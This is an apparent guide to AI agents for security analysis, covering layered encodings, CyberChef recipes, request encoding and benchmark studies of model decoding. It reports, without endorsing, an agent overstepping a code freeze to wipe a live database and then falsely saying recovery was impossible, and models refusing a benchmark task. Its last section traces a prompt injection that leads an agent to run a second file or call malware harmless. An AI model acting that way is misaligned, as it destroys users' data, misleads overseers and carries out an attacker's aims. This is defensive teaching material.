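In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent had access to the application's live database. On the ninth day, after Lemkin had told it to make no more changes, it ran a command that wiped the live data, and he lost records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin documented the episode publicly as it happened.

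The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones automatically.

News reports often repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text, not a record of the cause. It is better established that only an instruction not to change anything protected the live data, and that the agent could violate it with one command. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement about the rollback, the loss could have become permanent, so developers should test recovery before the agent starts work.

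### A check before the first request

The agent should not start until someone can answer all five of these questions:

1. Has the site's owner agreed to this use, and do the terms of service allow it?
2. Which account will the agent use, and what could it see or spend there?
3. Does each request read or write? If nobody knows, treat it as a write.
4. How many requests a minute will the site receive, counting retries and parallel agents, and has the owner accepted that rate?
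5. How can each change be undone, and has anyone tried it?

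## Undoing and building layers of encoding

Data in web requests and malicious scripts often has several layers of encoding. A script's author may compress a command, convert the result to Base64 and put that text in a web address. An agent analysing the script has to remove the layers starting with the outermost, while an agent sending requests has to encode its own data in the order the server expects.

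### What each encoding does to bytes

A file is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Hexadecimal, or hex, writes every byte as two characters from 0–9 and A–F, so the text is twice as long as the data. The word "Man" is 4D 61 6E in hex.

Base64 takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and looks up each group in a list of 64 characters. For "Man" the groups have the values 19, 22, 5 and 46, which give `TWFu`. If one byte remains at the end, the encoder writes two characters and two equals signs. If two remain, it writes three characters and one equals sign. The URL-safe variant, base64url, replaces `+` and `/` with `-` and `_` and often omits the equals signs.

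URL encoding, or percent-encoding, writes a byte as a percent sign followed by its hex value. Programs use it for characters that have a special role in web addresses, such as `&` and `?`, or that aren't allowed in them. A space becomes `%20` in an address but can become `+` in form data, according to MDN's *percent encoding*, so a decoder has to use the same rule as the encoder.

A character set determines which bytes represent which characters. UTF-8 uses one byte for each unaccented English letter, digit and common punctuation mark, and two to four bytes for everything else. For example, "é" is C3 A9. UTF-16LE uses two bytes for most characters and puts the less significant byte first, so "Man" becomes 4D 00 61 00 6E 00. Base64-encoded PowerShell commands must be in UTF-16LE. An agent that reads such a command as UTF-8 finds a zero byte after every letter.

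Compression replaces repeated sequences with short references and gives common values shorter codes. The gzip format adds a header and trailer totaling at least 18 bytes, so the 3-byte text "Man" grows to 23 bytes.

XOR compares the data with a key bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever the two differ. Applying the same key again restores the data. With the one-byte key 2A, "Man" becomes 67 4B 44, or "gKD" as text. Malware authors often use a short XOR key and leave it in the program, where an analyst can find it.

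| Format | Marks | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | Only 0–9 and A–F; even length | Hashes and some decimal numbers look the same |
| Base64 | Letters, digits, `+` and `/`; length a multiple of four; up to two `=` at the end | Any four-letter English word is also legal Base64 |
| URL encoding | `%` followed by two hex digits | The text may contain a literal percent sign |
| UTF-8 | In longer characters, every byte after the first lies between 80 and BF | Plain English has the same bytes in many character sets |
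| UTF-16LE | Every second byte is zero in English text; may begin with FF FE | Short data of even length usually decodes without an error |
| gzip | Begins with 1F 8B | Two bytes can match by chance |
| XOR | No signature; a run of zero bytes becomes a repetition of the key | Every key produces some output |

An outer layer changes these marks in predictable ways. In Base64, gzip data begins with `H4sI`, and English text stored as UTF-16LE contains many capital As. For example, "Man" becomes `TQBhAG4A`.

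### The decoding loop

The agent first inspects the data's length, opening bytes and the characters it contains. It should also check where the data came from, because a script that passes a string to a Base64 function usually shows how the string is encoded. The model then proposes one transform, and a tool applies it to the stored data, because the model can make mistakes when it writes out the decoded text itself.

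Code tests the result of each transform and records the transform, its settings, the test results and the handles of the input and output. If the tests support the guess, the output becomes the next input. Otherwise the agent returns to the last good result and tries something else. The record should include failed attempts so that the model does not repeat them.

The tests differ a lot in strength. A two-byte file signature such as 1F 8B appears by chance at the start of about one in 65,536 random inputs, often enough to mislead a search through many files. Length is more useful for ruling out guesses, because hex needs an even number of characters and Base64 without its equals signs can never have a length one more than a multiple of four.

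If decoded bytes are valid UTF-8, they are stronger evidence of a correct decoding the longer they are. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, notes that data in another encoding is unlikely to pass as UTF-8, and that the chance falls as the data gets longer. Under the format's rules, about 2.8% of random six-byte strings are valid UTF-8, compared with about one in a million random 24-byte strings.

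A checksum is even stronger evidence that data was decoded correctly. The gzip trailer holds a 32-bit checksum of the original data, which random data would match about once in 4.3 billion attempts. But *GZIP file format specification version 4.3* (Deutsch, 1996) does not require a decompressor to check it, so a developer should choose a library that does.

Re-encoding the decoded output should reproduce the input. This round-trip check finds data that a lenient decoder has dropped or altered. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) requires decoders to reject characters outside the alphabet unless another specification allows them. The email standard MIME allows them, partly because it breaks Base64 into lines of at most 76 characters. Some decoders also ignore leftover bits at the end, so they decode all sixteen strings from `Zg==` to `Zv==` as the letter "f",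 but re-encoding "f" produces only `Zg==`.

A failed round trip can also be harmless. The encoder may use lower-case hex or different line breaks. Two compression programs can produce different files from the same data, so the checksum is the better test for compressed data.

### Two ways to decode 54574675

Suppose a script contains the string `54574675` and nothing nearby shows how to read it. All eight characters are valid in both hex and Base64.

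| Input | Transform | Output | Valid UTF-8? | Does re-encoding recover the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `54574675` | Hex | `TWFu` | Yes | Yes |
| `TWFu` | Base64 | `Man` | Yes | Yes |
| `54574675` | Base64 | E7 8E 7B E3 AE F9 | No | Yes |

The decoder raises no error in the last row because any eight characters from the Base64 alphabet represent six bytes. The round trip also succeeds, but this shows only that the decoder lost nothing. Only the UTF-8 test distinguishes the two readings. E7 begins a three-byte character, so the next two bytes must both lie between 80 and BF, and 7B does not. F9 never occurs in UTF-8.

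This failure doesn't rule out Base64, because the six bytes could be part of a key or an image. They are also valid UTF-16LE for two Chinese characters and a private-use character. The agent should prefer the hex reading, since both of its steps produce text, but keep the Base64 reading in its record.

A decoded value of "Man" is weak evidence that the decoding is correct because it is so short. Three random bytes are all English letters about once in 120 attempts. If an agent tried all 255 nonzero one-byte XOR keys on three random bytes, it could expect about two results that are all letters. The agent therefore needs other evidence, such as code that compares the decoded value with "Man".

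The agent could try to decode "Man" as Base64, since some decoders accept text without equals signs. They turn "Man" into the bytes 31 A9, which are not valid UTF-8. Encoding those bytes again gives `Mak` instead of "Man", because the decoder discarded the last two bits of the "n". Both results are evidence against another layer, so the agent can stop at "Man".

### Storing a chain as a CyberChef recipe

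CyberChef is a free web application from GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, for decoding and transforming data. An analyst there began looking for such a tool in 2014 because writing a short script for every transformation took too long, according to *How GCHQ made its CyberChef app open source*. The agency released the code as open source in November 2016.

The user arranges operations in order, and CyberChef stores the chain as a recipe, which is a list of operation names and their settings. A separate server version accepts the same recipe with an input over the web. ZAP (2026) describes how the ZAP scanner can call this server from its own decoding scripts. A request for the hex example could look like this:

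```json
{
  "input": "54574675",
  "recipe": [
    { "op": "From Hex", "args": ["None"] },
    { "op": "From Base64", "args": ["A-Za-z0-9+/=", false, true] }
  ]
}
```

`None` means nothing separates the hex pairs. By default, CyberChef's Base64 step silently removes characters outside the Base64 alphabet; `false` turns this off, and `true` turns on strict checking. Another analyst can run the recipe on the next sample without a model. The record should also name the CyberChef version, since a later release may change an operation.

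An agent should save the output of every step as well as the final result, because data can be lost between steps without causing an error. In an example from GCHQ's *CyberChef server*, the recipe converts "One, two, three, four." into decimal numbers, changes the byte order and computes a hash with MD4, an old hash function. The reply is a 32-digit hash beginning `31d6cfe0`, which looks ordinary but is the MD4 hash of an empty string. The hash operation evidently received no data, yet the reply contains no error.

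CyberChef is also available to agents over MCP. One server listed in Glama's *CyberChef MCP Server* offers a tool that runs a whole recipe and 463 tools that each run one operation. The recipe tool is usually the better choice because it needs only one schema. Operation names must match exactly. The server in Glama's *mcp cyberchef* has a tool that checks a recipe and suggests corrections before the agent runs it.

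The CyberChef web application processes data in the browser without uploading it, except for three operations listed in its help text (CyberChef, 2026), which draw maps, look up domain names and send web requests. A developer should disable these operations for an agent that handles hostile data. Sharing a recipe can also reveal data because, according to GCHQ, a CyberChef link can include the input as well as the operations.

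A decoder reads hostile data and can itself have flaws. In CyberChef versions before 11.2.0, an attacker could combine the chart operation with others to place malicious code in the output page, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-57439 Detail*. A downloaded copy never updates itself, so someone has to replace the copy on an isolated analysis machine.

### How CyberChef searches for a chain

CyberChef's Magic operation looks for a recipe automatically. According to CyberChef's technical description, the operation compares the data with patterns for common encodings and runs every operation whose pattern matches. It then checks each output for further patterns, down to a depth the user sets.

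The pattern for standard Base64 matches `54574675`, so the search also follows the wrong branch from the example. Magic ranks the branches by four main signs:

- The output begins with a known file signature.
- The output is valid UTF-8.
- The output has low entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the byte values are spread, from 0 to 8 bits per byte, and random data scores high.
- The byte frequencies resemble those of a human language. Magic compares them with Wikipedia text in 38 languages, or 245 if the user asks for more.

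An intensive mode also tries more than 40 character sets, seven bit rotations and all 255 one-byte XOR keys. Entropy cannot identify the right key, because XOR with a single byte swaps byte values one for one, so every key gives the same entropy. The ranking then depends on the other signs, which work poorly on short or non-textual data. The number of branches also grows quickly with each layer. Two XOR layers separated by a Base64 layer have 255 × 255 = 65,025 key combinations.

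Magic's scores are useful for ranking but do not measure confidence. In another of GCHQ's examples, it correctly turns hex into "One, two, three, four." and ranks English first, but gives English a probability of about three in a trillion. The probability is so low because a short list of numbers does not have the letter frequencies of an encyclopedia. An agent that read this figure as the chance that the decoding was right would reject the correct answer.

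The search is more reliable if the analyst supplies a crib, a piece of text that the answer should contain, such as `http`. It also helps if the agent ignores very short candidates. One pattern in ecosyste.ms' *cyberchef recipes* requires at least 30 Base64 characters, though it still matches a 64-digit hash.

### When a short script is better

CyberChef suits decoding that takes a fixed series of standard operations, called a recipe. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which malicious scripts hold web addresses and other indicators of compromise, the traces that defenders search for. Some appear directly in the text, some can be recovered with common transforms alone, and others depend on the program's own logic. A recipe handles the second kind well, but the third usually needs code.

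Suppose a malicious program changes its XOR key after every byte. An agent can reproduce the routine in a few lines of Python:

```python
def decode(data: bytes) -> bytes:
    key, out = 0x2A, bytearray()
    for byte in data:
        out.append(byte ^ key)
        key = (key + 7) % 256
    return bytes(out)
```

The agent should write its own version of the decoding routine instead of running the malware's code, which may do more than decode. Zeltser gives custom decoders as an example of what agents can write when standard tools fall short, and advises analysts to treat an agent's conclusions as hypotheses. The agent can test a decoder on strings whose decoded values are already known. Josefsson supplies these for standard Base64, such as `Zm9vYmFy`, which must decode to "foobar". For a custom routine, the agent needs at least one string whose decoded value is known from another source.

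A script is also better for processing thousands of files, making decisions that depend on earlier results, and enforcing limits on time and output. CyberChef's help text suggests working out a solution in the application and then turning it into a script.

### Building a request in the right order

When an agent builds a request, each format needs its own encoding. Suppose an online shop accepts a JSON filter inside a web address, and the agent wants to search for `6" lamp & shade`. In JSON, a quotation mark inside a string needs a backslash. In the address, the quotation marks, braces and ampersand need URL encoding. The JSON goes inside the address, so the client has to write it first:

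```text
Value:       6" lamp & shade
As JSON:     {"q":"6\" lamp & shade"}
In the URL:  ?filter=%7B%22q%22%3A%226%5C%22%20lamp%20%26%20shade%22%7D
```

The server removes the URL encoding, parses the JSON and recovers the original value. If the client URL-encodes the value first and then places it in JSON, this happens:

```text
URL-encoded:         6%22%20lamp%20%26%20shade
Placed in JSON:      {"q":"6%22%20lamp%20%26%20shade"}
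After URL decoding:  {"q":"6" lamp & shade"}
```

The quotation mark after the 6 now ends the string, so the server rejects the JSON. A test with `lamp` would not have exposed the mistake, because that word needs no encoding in either format.

Many web libraries URL-encode parameters automatically, which can hide the mistake of encoding a value beforehand. The library encodes each percent sign in the value, so `%22` becomes `%2522`. The server decodes once and receives valid JSON, but searches for the literal text `6%22%20lamp%20%26%20shade`. It probably finds nothing and returns status 200. A developer should therefore pass unencoded values to the library and test with a value that contains a quotation mark, an ampersand, a percent sign and an accented letter.

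The IETF's *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, the internet standard for web addresses, forbids encoding or decoding the same string more than once. For example, a shop's voucher code `SAVE%20` becomes `SAVE%2520` in an address. Decoding it once restores the code, but decoding it again turns `%20` into a space, so the voucher no longer works.

`%25` in an address can be correct. *URI Percent Encoding Ignorance Level 2* (2012) explains that a complete web address used as a value inside another address needs its own layer of encoding. The agent should remove one layer each time it extracts a value, instead of decoding until no percent signs remain.

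The IETF standard also requires a program to split an address into its parts before decoding them. In `?q=lamp%26shade&size=20`, the search term is `lamp&shade`. If the program decodes first, it treats the encoded ampersand as a separator and reads the term as `lamp`.

Decoders can also handle malformed input differently. The standard decoder in the Go programming language rejects `%%32%65`, while the decoding method in the web standard for browsers turns it into `%2e`. An agent that needs to know how a particular server decodes an address should test with that server's decoder.

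### Signatures and exact bytes

A sender computes a digital signature from the exact bytes of a message, so a change that does not affect the meaning can still make the signature invalid. For example, `{"total":33}` and `{"total": 33}` contain the same data, but the second has an extra space, so a signature for one is invalid for the other. If a site's owner has issued a signing key to the client, the client should encode the message once, then sign and send those exact bytes. A common error is to sign one version of the JSON and then pass the data to a web library that re-encodes it with different spacing.

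UTF-16 text may begin with the bytes FF FE, an invisible mark that shows the byte order. Hoffman and Yergeau (2000), in *UTF-16, an encoding of ISO 10646*, warn that removing such a mark can affect a digital signature, because the signature may cover every character.

An agent should keep the original data after decoding it. Many sites, for example, use JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) as session credentials. A signed token usually has two base64url sections of JSON followed by a signature. A recipe in ecosyste.ms' *cyberchef-recipes* removes any URL encoding, decodes the sections, discards the signature and formats the JSON for reading. The signature covers the encoded text of the first two sections, so an agent cannot rebuild a valid token from the formatted JSON. Decoding a token does not verify it, because anyone can encode a false name or expiry date.

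### When to stop

The agent has finished decoding when the output is readable and the tests support every step. The text remains untrusted because it may contain hostile instructions. In other cases, further decoding cannot help, and the agent should report what it found and why it stopped.

For encrypted data, the agent can search the surrounding code for a key or ask the analyst, but trying more encodings will not help. Long encrypted or compressed data has an entropy close to 8 bits per byte, so the agent should check for compression signatures before concluding that the data is encrypted. Entropy is of little use on short data. A 32-byte key, for example, can contain at most 32 different byte values, so its measured entropy cannot exceed 5 bits per byte.

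Decoding cannot reverse a hash, but a Base64 decoder accepts common hashes without an error because their lengths of 32, 40 or 64 hex digits are all valid Base64 lengths. A 64-digit hash decodes to 48 meaningless bytes. If the agent has a likely original, it can hash that and compare the two hashes.

Random data, such as a session identifier, may have no hidden content. The agent should stop when the plausible transforms have failed and the surrounding code gives no further clue. A limit on the number of attempts keeps the model from trying transforms until some output happens to resemble a word. The agent should also stop if a transform returns its input unchanged or recreates an earlier result, which code can detect by comparing hashes.

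Compressed data can expand enormously. Gzip's usual compression method can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte file can produce roughly 10 gigabytes of output. The length in the gzip trailer is not a safe guide because it starts again from zero every 4 gibibytes (2³² bytes). A file that expands to 4 gibibytes and 100 bytes therefore has a stated length of 100. The decompressor has to enforce the limit while it runs:

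```python
import zlib

def gunzip(data: bytes, limit: int = 50_000_000) -> bytes:
    d = zlib.decompressobj(wbits=31)  # 31 selects the gzip format
    out = d.decompress(data, limit + 1)
    if len(out) > limit:
        raise ValueError(f"output exceeds {limit} bytes")
    if not d.eof:
        raise ValueError("gzip data ends early")
    if d.unused_data:
        raise ValueError(f"{len(d.unused_data)} bytes left over")
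    return out
```

Python's `zlib` library also verifies the checksum and the stated length. The last test matters because a gzip file can contain several compressed parts in a row, and a tool that reads only the first would miss the rest. The orchestrator should also limit the number of layers and the total output of the whole chain, since the chain could fill the disk even if each step stays within its own limit.

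## How reliably models decode, with and without tools

In the decoding loop, the model chooses a transform and a tool applies it. The model can also skip the tool and write out the decoded text itself. This saves a tool call, but a reader can't tell from the answer whether the model decoded the string or guessed.

### One layer

Current models rarely fail to decode a single layer of a common encoding. In October 2026, Tailor, Pan and colleagues gave three of the smaller commercial models texts that contained encoded messages, as a control for a larger experiment in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 86 of 87 Base64 messages, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered all 87. Of 56 hexadecimal messages, the three models recovered 53, 55 and 55 respectively.

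The scoring was lenient because it compared only letters and ignored case. That matters little for a message written in words, but a model could get every digit of an IP address wrong and still pass.

Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, hid an IP address in each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs, using twelve methods, and asked five models, mostly from 2024, to find it. When the address was encoded in Base64, four models found it in every program and the fifth missed it in 1%. When the address was encrypted with XOR, with the key and the decryption routine beside it, the success rate fell to almost zero for all five.

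The prompt called for only a short JSON answer, which left the models no room to work through the XOR byte by byte. The prompt's format may therefore have contributed to the failure, and the result is weak evidence about newer models that write out intermediate steps before answering.

### SCRIPTIOC-BENCH

Real malware is harder, because the analyst has to find the encoded value before decoding it. SCRIPTIOC-BENCH, which Kim and colleagues published in September 2026, contains 634 malicious scripts in JavaScript, PowerShell and VBScript. Two security experts listed the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and file names that can be worked out from each script without running it. The models had to find the same indicators of compromise (IOCs), also without running anything.

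The main score is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), so it is low if either is low. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best F1 of the ten models, 65.4. Its precision was 68.6%, so nearly a third of what it reported was wrong, and its recall was 62.4%, so it missed more than a third of what was there. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.0, and the best of three conventional pattern-matching programs scored 22.4. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 refused the task, so Kim and colleagues left them out.

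The average combines very different results for the three kinds of indicator described earlier: those directly visible in the script, those that need only fixed transforms, and those that depend on program logic. A fixed transform is either reassembly (joining or reordering pieces of text already in the script) or transcoding (reversing an encoding such as Base64). The table gives the number of indicators of each kind and the recall of five models.

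| Kind of indicator | Number | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Coder 480B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 858 | 66.9% | 88.2% | 85.5% | 89.4% | 91.7% |
| One reassembly | 230 | 27.8% | 68.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| One transcoding | 85 | 16.5% | 63.5% | 67.1% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Two operations | 156 | 2.6% | 54.5% | 53.8% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Three or more operations | 21 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
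| Program logic | 1,230 | 1.5% | 13.8% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 35.4% |

Most of these models have their lowest recall on long chains, but long chains are rare. About four-fifths of the indicators that GPT-5.6 Terra missed depended on program logic. Values that a script builds in a loop were the hardest of these, and the three leading models recovered only 4% to 17% of them.

The figures for program logic may also overstate the models' ability. Of the 634 scripts, 383 date from 2015 to 2017 and come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered 38.9% of the program-dependent indicators in those old scripts. In the recent ones, it recovered 10.7% in JavaScript, 20.0% in PowerShell and 31.4% in VBScript. Memorisation could explain the gap, but differences between the scripts could also contribute. Many of the old scripts just try one download address after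 another, and the recent JavaScript files are much longer, at about 326,000 tokens on average compared with 13,000.

Ordinary code does better than models on fixed transforms. Kim and colleagues wrote a decoder that tries 16 common operations in combination, and used it to sort the indicators into levels. They labelled an indicator "fixed-transform" if its value appeared anywhere in the decoder's output, so the decoder exposes all 492 of these indicators by definition. GPT-5.6 Terra found about 80% of them. A model can still help identify which of the decoder's many outputs matter, which the decoder can't do.

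### How errors compound in a chain

If each step of a chain succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered 82.4% of the indicators that needed one transcoding step, so it should recover 0.824² ≈ 68% after two steps and 0.824³ ≈ 56% after three. It recovered 69.9% after two steps, close to the prediction, but only 19.0% after three or more.

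The comparison is only indicative, for several reasons:

- The operations are mixed. Of the 177 indicators that needed two or more operations, 165 combined reassembly with transcoding, and reassembly is easier. Even the figure for one transcoding step mostly reflects JavaScript escapes, which write a character as a code such as `\u0068`. Only seven of those 85 indicators used plain Base64.
- The last group includes chains of more than three steps.
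- The groups come from different scripts, which may differ in length and difficulty. The last group has only 21 indicators, of which the model found four. If several came from the same script, one mistake could have lost them all.
- Recall includes finding the indicator as well as decoding it. The model missed 8.3% of the indicators that needed no decoding, and the formula counts that loss again at every step.

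The drop is probably too large for chain length alone to explain. Kim and colleagues' decoder searched at most four levels deep, and four independent steps would still give 46%. Either the steps in long chains are harder, or an early error makes later errors more likely.

Encodings give a clear reason for the second possibility. If the model writes one wrong character in a Base64 string, the next decoding step gets one or two bytes wrong. If it leaves a character out, everything after that point shifts and usually becomes unreadable. A model that expects a web address may then fill in a likely one.

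*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same kind of calculation and explicitly assumes that accuracy stays constant from step to step and that the model never corrects a mistake. In its experiments, accuracy changed over a long task and models sometimes corrected themselves. The formula is therefore a useful baseline but a poor forecast for any particular chain.

### String tools on one small model

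An exact decoding tool should remove errors within each step. Kim and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. They gave it tools for Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding, XOR, joining and reversing text, and similar operations. They also trained a second version on malicious and harmless JavaScript, with no examples of tool use, and tested it with and without the tools.

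The tools raised recall of directly visible indicators, which needed no decoding, from 67% to 73%. But they lowered recall of fixed-transform indicators, which they were designed for. Training raised recall of fixed-transform indicators from 17% to 22%, mostly by improving reassembly. Tools and training each raised precision from its starting point of 31%, but it reached 48% only when they were combined. None of the four versions recovered more than 3% of the indicators that depended on program logic.

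A tool can run a step correctly only after the model has noticed the encoded string, chosen the right operation and supplied the right input. In this test the model supplied the input as text, so it had to copy each encoded string into the call and often the result into the next one. The design with handles described earlier avoids this copying, but Kim and colleagues did not test it. The tool calls also lengthened the conversation, and more of the final answers were in a form the scoring program could not read. The versions with tools had half as much room for output, and no script could use more than ten model calls.

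The gain on visible indicators probably came from better attention to the script. Qwen3-8B often reported example addresses from its instructions when it had no tools, but did this much less often with them.

Kim and colleagues tested the tools with one small model, Qwen3-8B, and none of the leading models, so their results can't show whether tools help with decoding in general. Qwen3-8B had a context window of 32,000 tokens, so the orchestrator had to split long scripts into pieces. A stronger model would probably choose tools more accurately and make fewer formatting mistakes, but it would have less to gain because it already decodes better unaided. Most of the training scripts came from the same public collection as the old test scripts, so the gains from training may be smaller on new malware.

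### Exact tools, wrong inputs

Pai and Xian (2026) tested copying separately from arithmetic in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did all the arithmetic exactly, so the model only had to make the calls in order and copy four large numbers from each call to the next.

The main set of runs produced 34 hashes, of which 21 were correct. The 13 wrong hashes looked just like correct ones. Another 71 runs gave no answer, though some were development runs the researchers had stopped. If each call were 99% reliable and errors were independent, only about 14% of runs would succeed. The success rate of 21 in 34 among finished runs corresponds to about 99.75% reliability per call.

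The tools worked correctly in every failed run. The model usually put the four numbers in the wrong order, or skipped or repeated a call. In seven long runs it jumped from round 39 of the calculation to round 48, and all seven failed.

The orchestrator also affected the results. Some model providers discard the model's earlier reasoning when the next request arrives, and without it, runs usually broke down within the first 12 to 24 calls. A developer should check that both the orchestrator and the provider preserve this reasoning.

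An agent can compute a hash with one tool call, so it doesn't need 196. Toda and Mori applied the same principle by building a composite tool so that the model doesn't have to handle hashes itself. Similarly, a recipe can run every step of a decoding chain in one call and save the intermediate results.

### What wrong answers look like

Kim and colleagues sorted the false indicators by where they came from. Three kinds are particularly important for an analyst.

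Smaller models often copied an example from the prompt, such as `cdn.example.test`, especially when the real indicator depended on program logic. These copies made up 53% of the false indicators from an 80-billion-parameter Qwen coding model but about 8% of those from the 480-billion-parameter version. Ordinary code can remove them by comparing each answer with the prompt.

Leading models more often produced near-copies, which differ from the real indicator by a few characters. In one example, `24sports.ca` became `sports.ca`. Such an error is easy to miss, and it can do harm because the shortened domain may belong to someone unconnected to the attack.

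The third kind is a specific, plausible address that appears nowhere in the script, the prompt or the correct answers, such as `downprofits.ru`. These became more common as recovery got harder. An analyst can waste hours on such an address, and its absence from the script does not prove it false, because a correctly decoded address may not appear there either.

Agreement between runs of one model is weak confirmation, because a model can repeat the same false answer many times. In Morales and colleagues' study, the private network address 192.168.17.101 accounted for 206 of the 225 false answers they list, nearly all of them from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The same address in 200 scripts would look to an analyst like evidence of a common attacker.

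The scores also miss some small errors. The main SCRIPTIOC-BENCH score ignores everything after the question mark in a web address. When Kim and colleagues required the full address to match, GPT-5.6 Terra's F1 for web addresses fell from 65.0 to 59.4. The model's F1 for files was 81.9 on the folder but 61.4 on the full path, because scripts often use a standard folder and assemble the file name from fragments.

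An agent can make its answers easier to check by listing, in order, the transforms that produced each indicator. A program then reruns those transforms on the original script and compares the result with the agent's answer. An invented or slightly wrong address fails this check. A correctly decoded address passes but may still be harmless, since scripts also contact legitimate services.

### Deciding when to call a tool

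Agents don't always call a tool when they need one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (May 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues tested six open models on tasks that included decoding, hashing, arithmetic and looking up facts. Each kind of task had an easy version that most models could solve without a tool and a hard version that almost always required one.

Without special instructions, the models called tools too often. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. When told that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly, the models made fewer calls, but they also skipped calls they needed. Average accuracy across the six models fell by 6.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones. In security work, a few unnecessary decoding calls do less harm than a wrong indicator, so it is better not to discourage them in the prompt.

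On tasks with three dependent steps, some models called tools too rarely. Llama 3.3 70B made 985 calls on 450 such tasks and solved 62.4% of them. When Sun and colleagues steered it towards tools where it needed them, it made 1,789 calls and solved 80.3%.

A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it starts to write predicted fairly well whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to need one 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. On single-step tasks, using it cut tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The models' written reasoning about whether they needed a tool was a worse guide. This method requires access to the model's activations, which commercial providers usually do not give.

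A model may have memorised the MD5 hash of "hello", so a correct answer does not show that it can compute hashes. The paper's own appendix contains a decoding error, giving "CIPHER" for `NWTPYE` under a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number, here 11. The correct answer is "CLIENT". Both are six-letter words that begin with C, so a reader who doesn't do the calculation is unlikely to notice. The benchmark generates its tasks with code, so the error may affect only the printed example.

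### Decompression without a tool

Compression is a much harder test than Base64 because the meaning of each part of the data can depend on everything before it. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (January 2026), Maveli, Vergari and Cohen gave 15 open models the code for four compression methods and asked them to work out the results without running it. The largest model had 33 billion parameters.

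QwQ-32B, the strongest of the 15 models, had five attempts at each input. It correctly decompressed 53.2% of inputs compressed with run-length encoding, which replaces "AAAA" with "A, 4". The figure was 12.6% for LZW, which builds a dictionary of repeated sequences, and 7.9% for Huffman coding, which gives common characters shorter codes and forms part of gzip's usual method. None of the models compressed any input correctly with Huffman coding.

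Asking the models to review their own answers helped in the first round and very little after that. Even the first-round gain may be overstated, because the procedure stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct one, and an agent in real use would have no correct answer to check against. Maveli and colleagues also trained QwQ-32B on worked examples, which raised its success at decompressing LZW to 62.5% in one setting, but its success at Huffman compression stayed at zero.

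These models are small and old by current standards, so the percentages probably understate what leading models can do. Even if leading models do better, an agent has no reason to decompress data by reading it, because a decompression library gives the right answer in milliseconds and can verify a checksum.

### Choosing between the model, a tool and an analyst

A model can decode by reading when the string is short, has one layer of a standard encoding, and matters only for deciding what to try next. A tool should produce any value that goes into a report, a block list or another tool call, even if the model has already read it correctly. For fixed transforms, the agent can run an automatic decoder on the whole script and then choose among the outputs. If the value depends on program logic, the agent should write and test its own short decoding script.

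An analyst should take over when no sequence of decoding steps that code can replay produces the value, when two different decodings pass the tests, or when the value depends on something outside the file. An analyst should also approve any action that could harm an outsider, such as blocking a domain. People cannot check everything, since large malware-analysis platforms receive about 1.2 million new files a day, according to Kim and colleagues. They too recommend using conventional extractors, models and exact string tools for the first pass, and leaving the rest to analysts or specialised program analysis.

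Suppose a script contains three web addresses. The first is in Base64, so the model can read it directly and see that the script downloads something. A tool still decodes the copy that goes into the report. The second is encoded with the kind of changing XOR key described earlier, so the agent writes and tests its own decoder. The script builds the third from the name of the infected computer. The file does not contain that name, so the agent should report how the script forms the address, leave the missing part blank and pass the case to an analyst.

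## Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

A decoded script can contain text that its author wrote for the agent to read. If the agent treats that text as an instruction, the author has carried out a prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's prompt. In indirect injection, the main danger for security agents, the agent reads it in a web page, a file or a tool's output.

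Security agents are unusually exposed to hostile instructions. An office assistant reads mostly harmless email, but a malware analyst's agent spends its whole run reading files that criminals wrote, and a tester's agent reads whatever the target server sends. Security agents often have a shell, a client's credentials and access to internal networks, so one wrong tool call can do a lot of damage. Malicious requests are also harder to notice because they can resemble the agent's assigned work. A request to download and run a file would stand out in a calendar assistant's work, but an agent told to find and exploit flaws does this routinely.

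### From a string in a file to a tool call

Suppose an analyst asks an agent whether an unknown Windows program is dangerous. The program's author expected an agent to read the file, so they added a sentence that the program never uses.

1. The agent calls a tool that lists the readable text in the file. The tool works correctly and returns several hundred strings, including the planted sentence.
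2. The orchestrator adds this result to the conversation and sends everything to the model. The request now contains the analyst's question, the tool schemas and the author's sentence.
3. The sentence presents an extra step, such as fetching a second file and running it, as part of the analysis. The model adds the step to its plan.
4. The model writes a call to the shell tool. The call fits the schema, so the orchestrator runs it with the analyst's rights.

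A planted sentence can also do harm without any tool call, by persuading the model to report the file as harmless.

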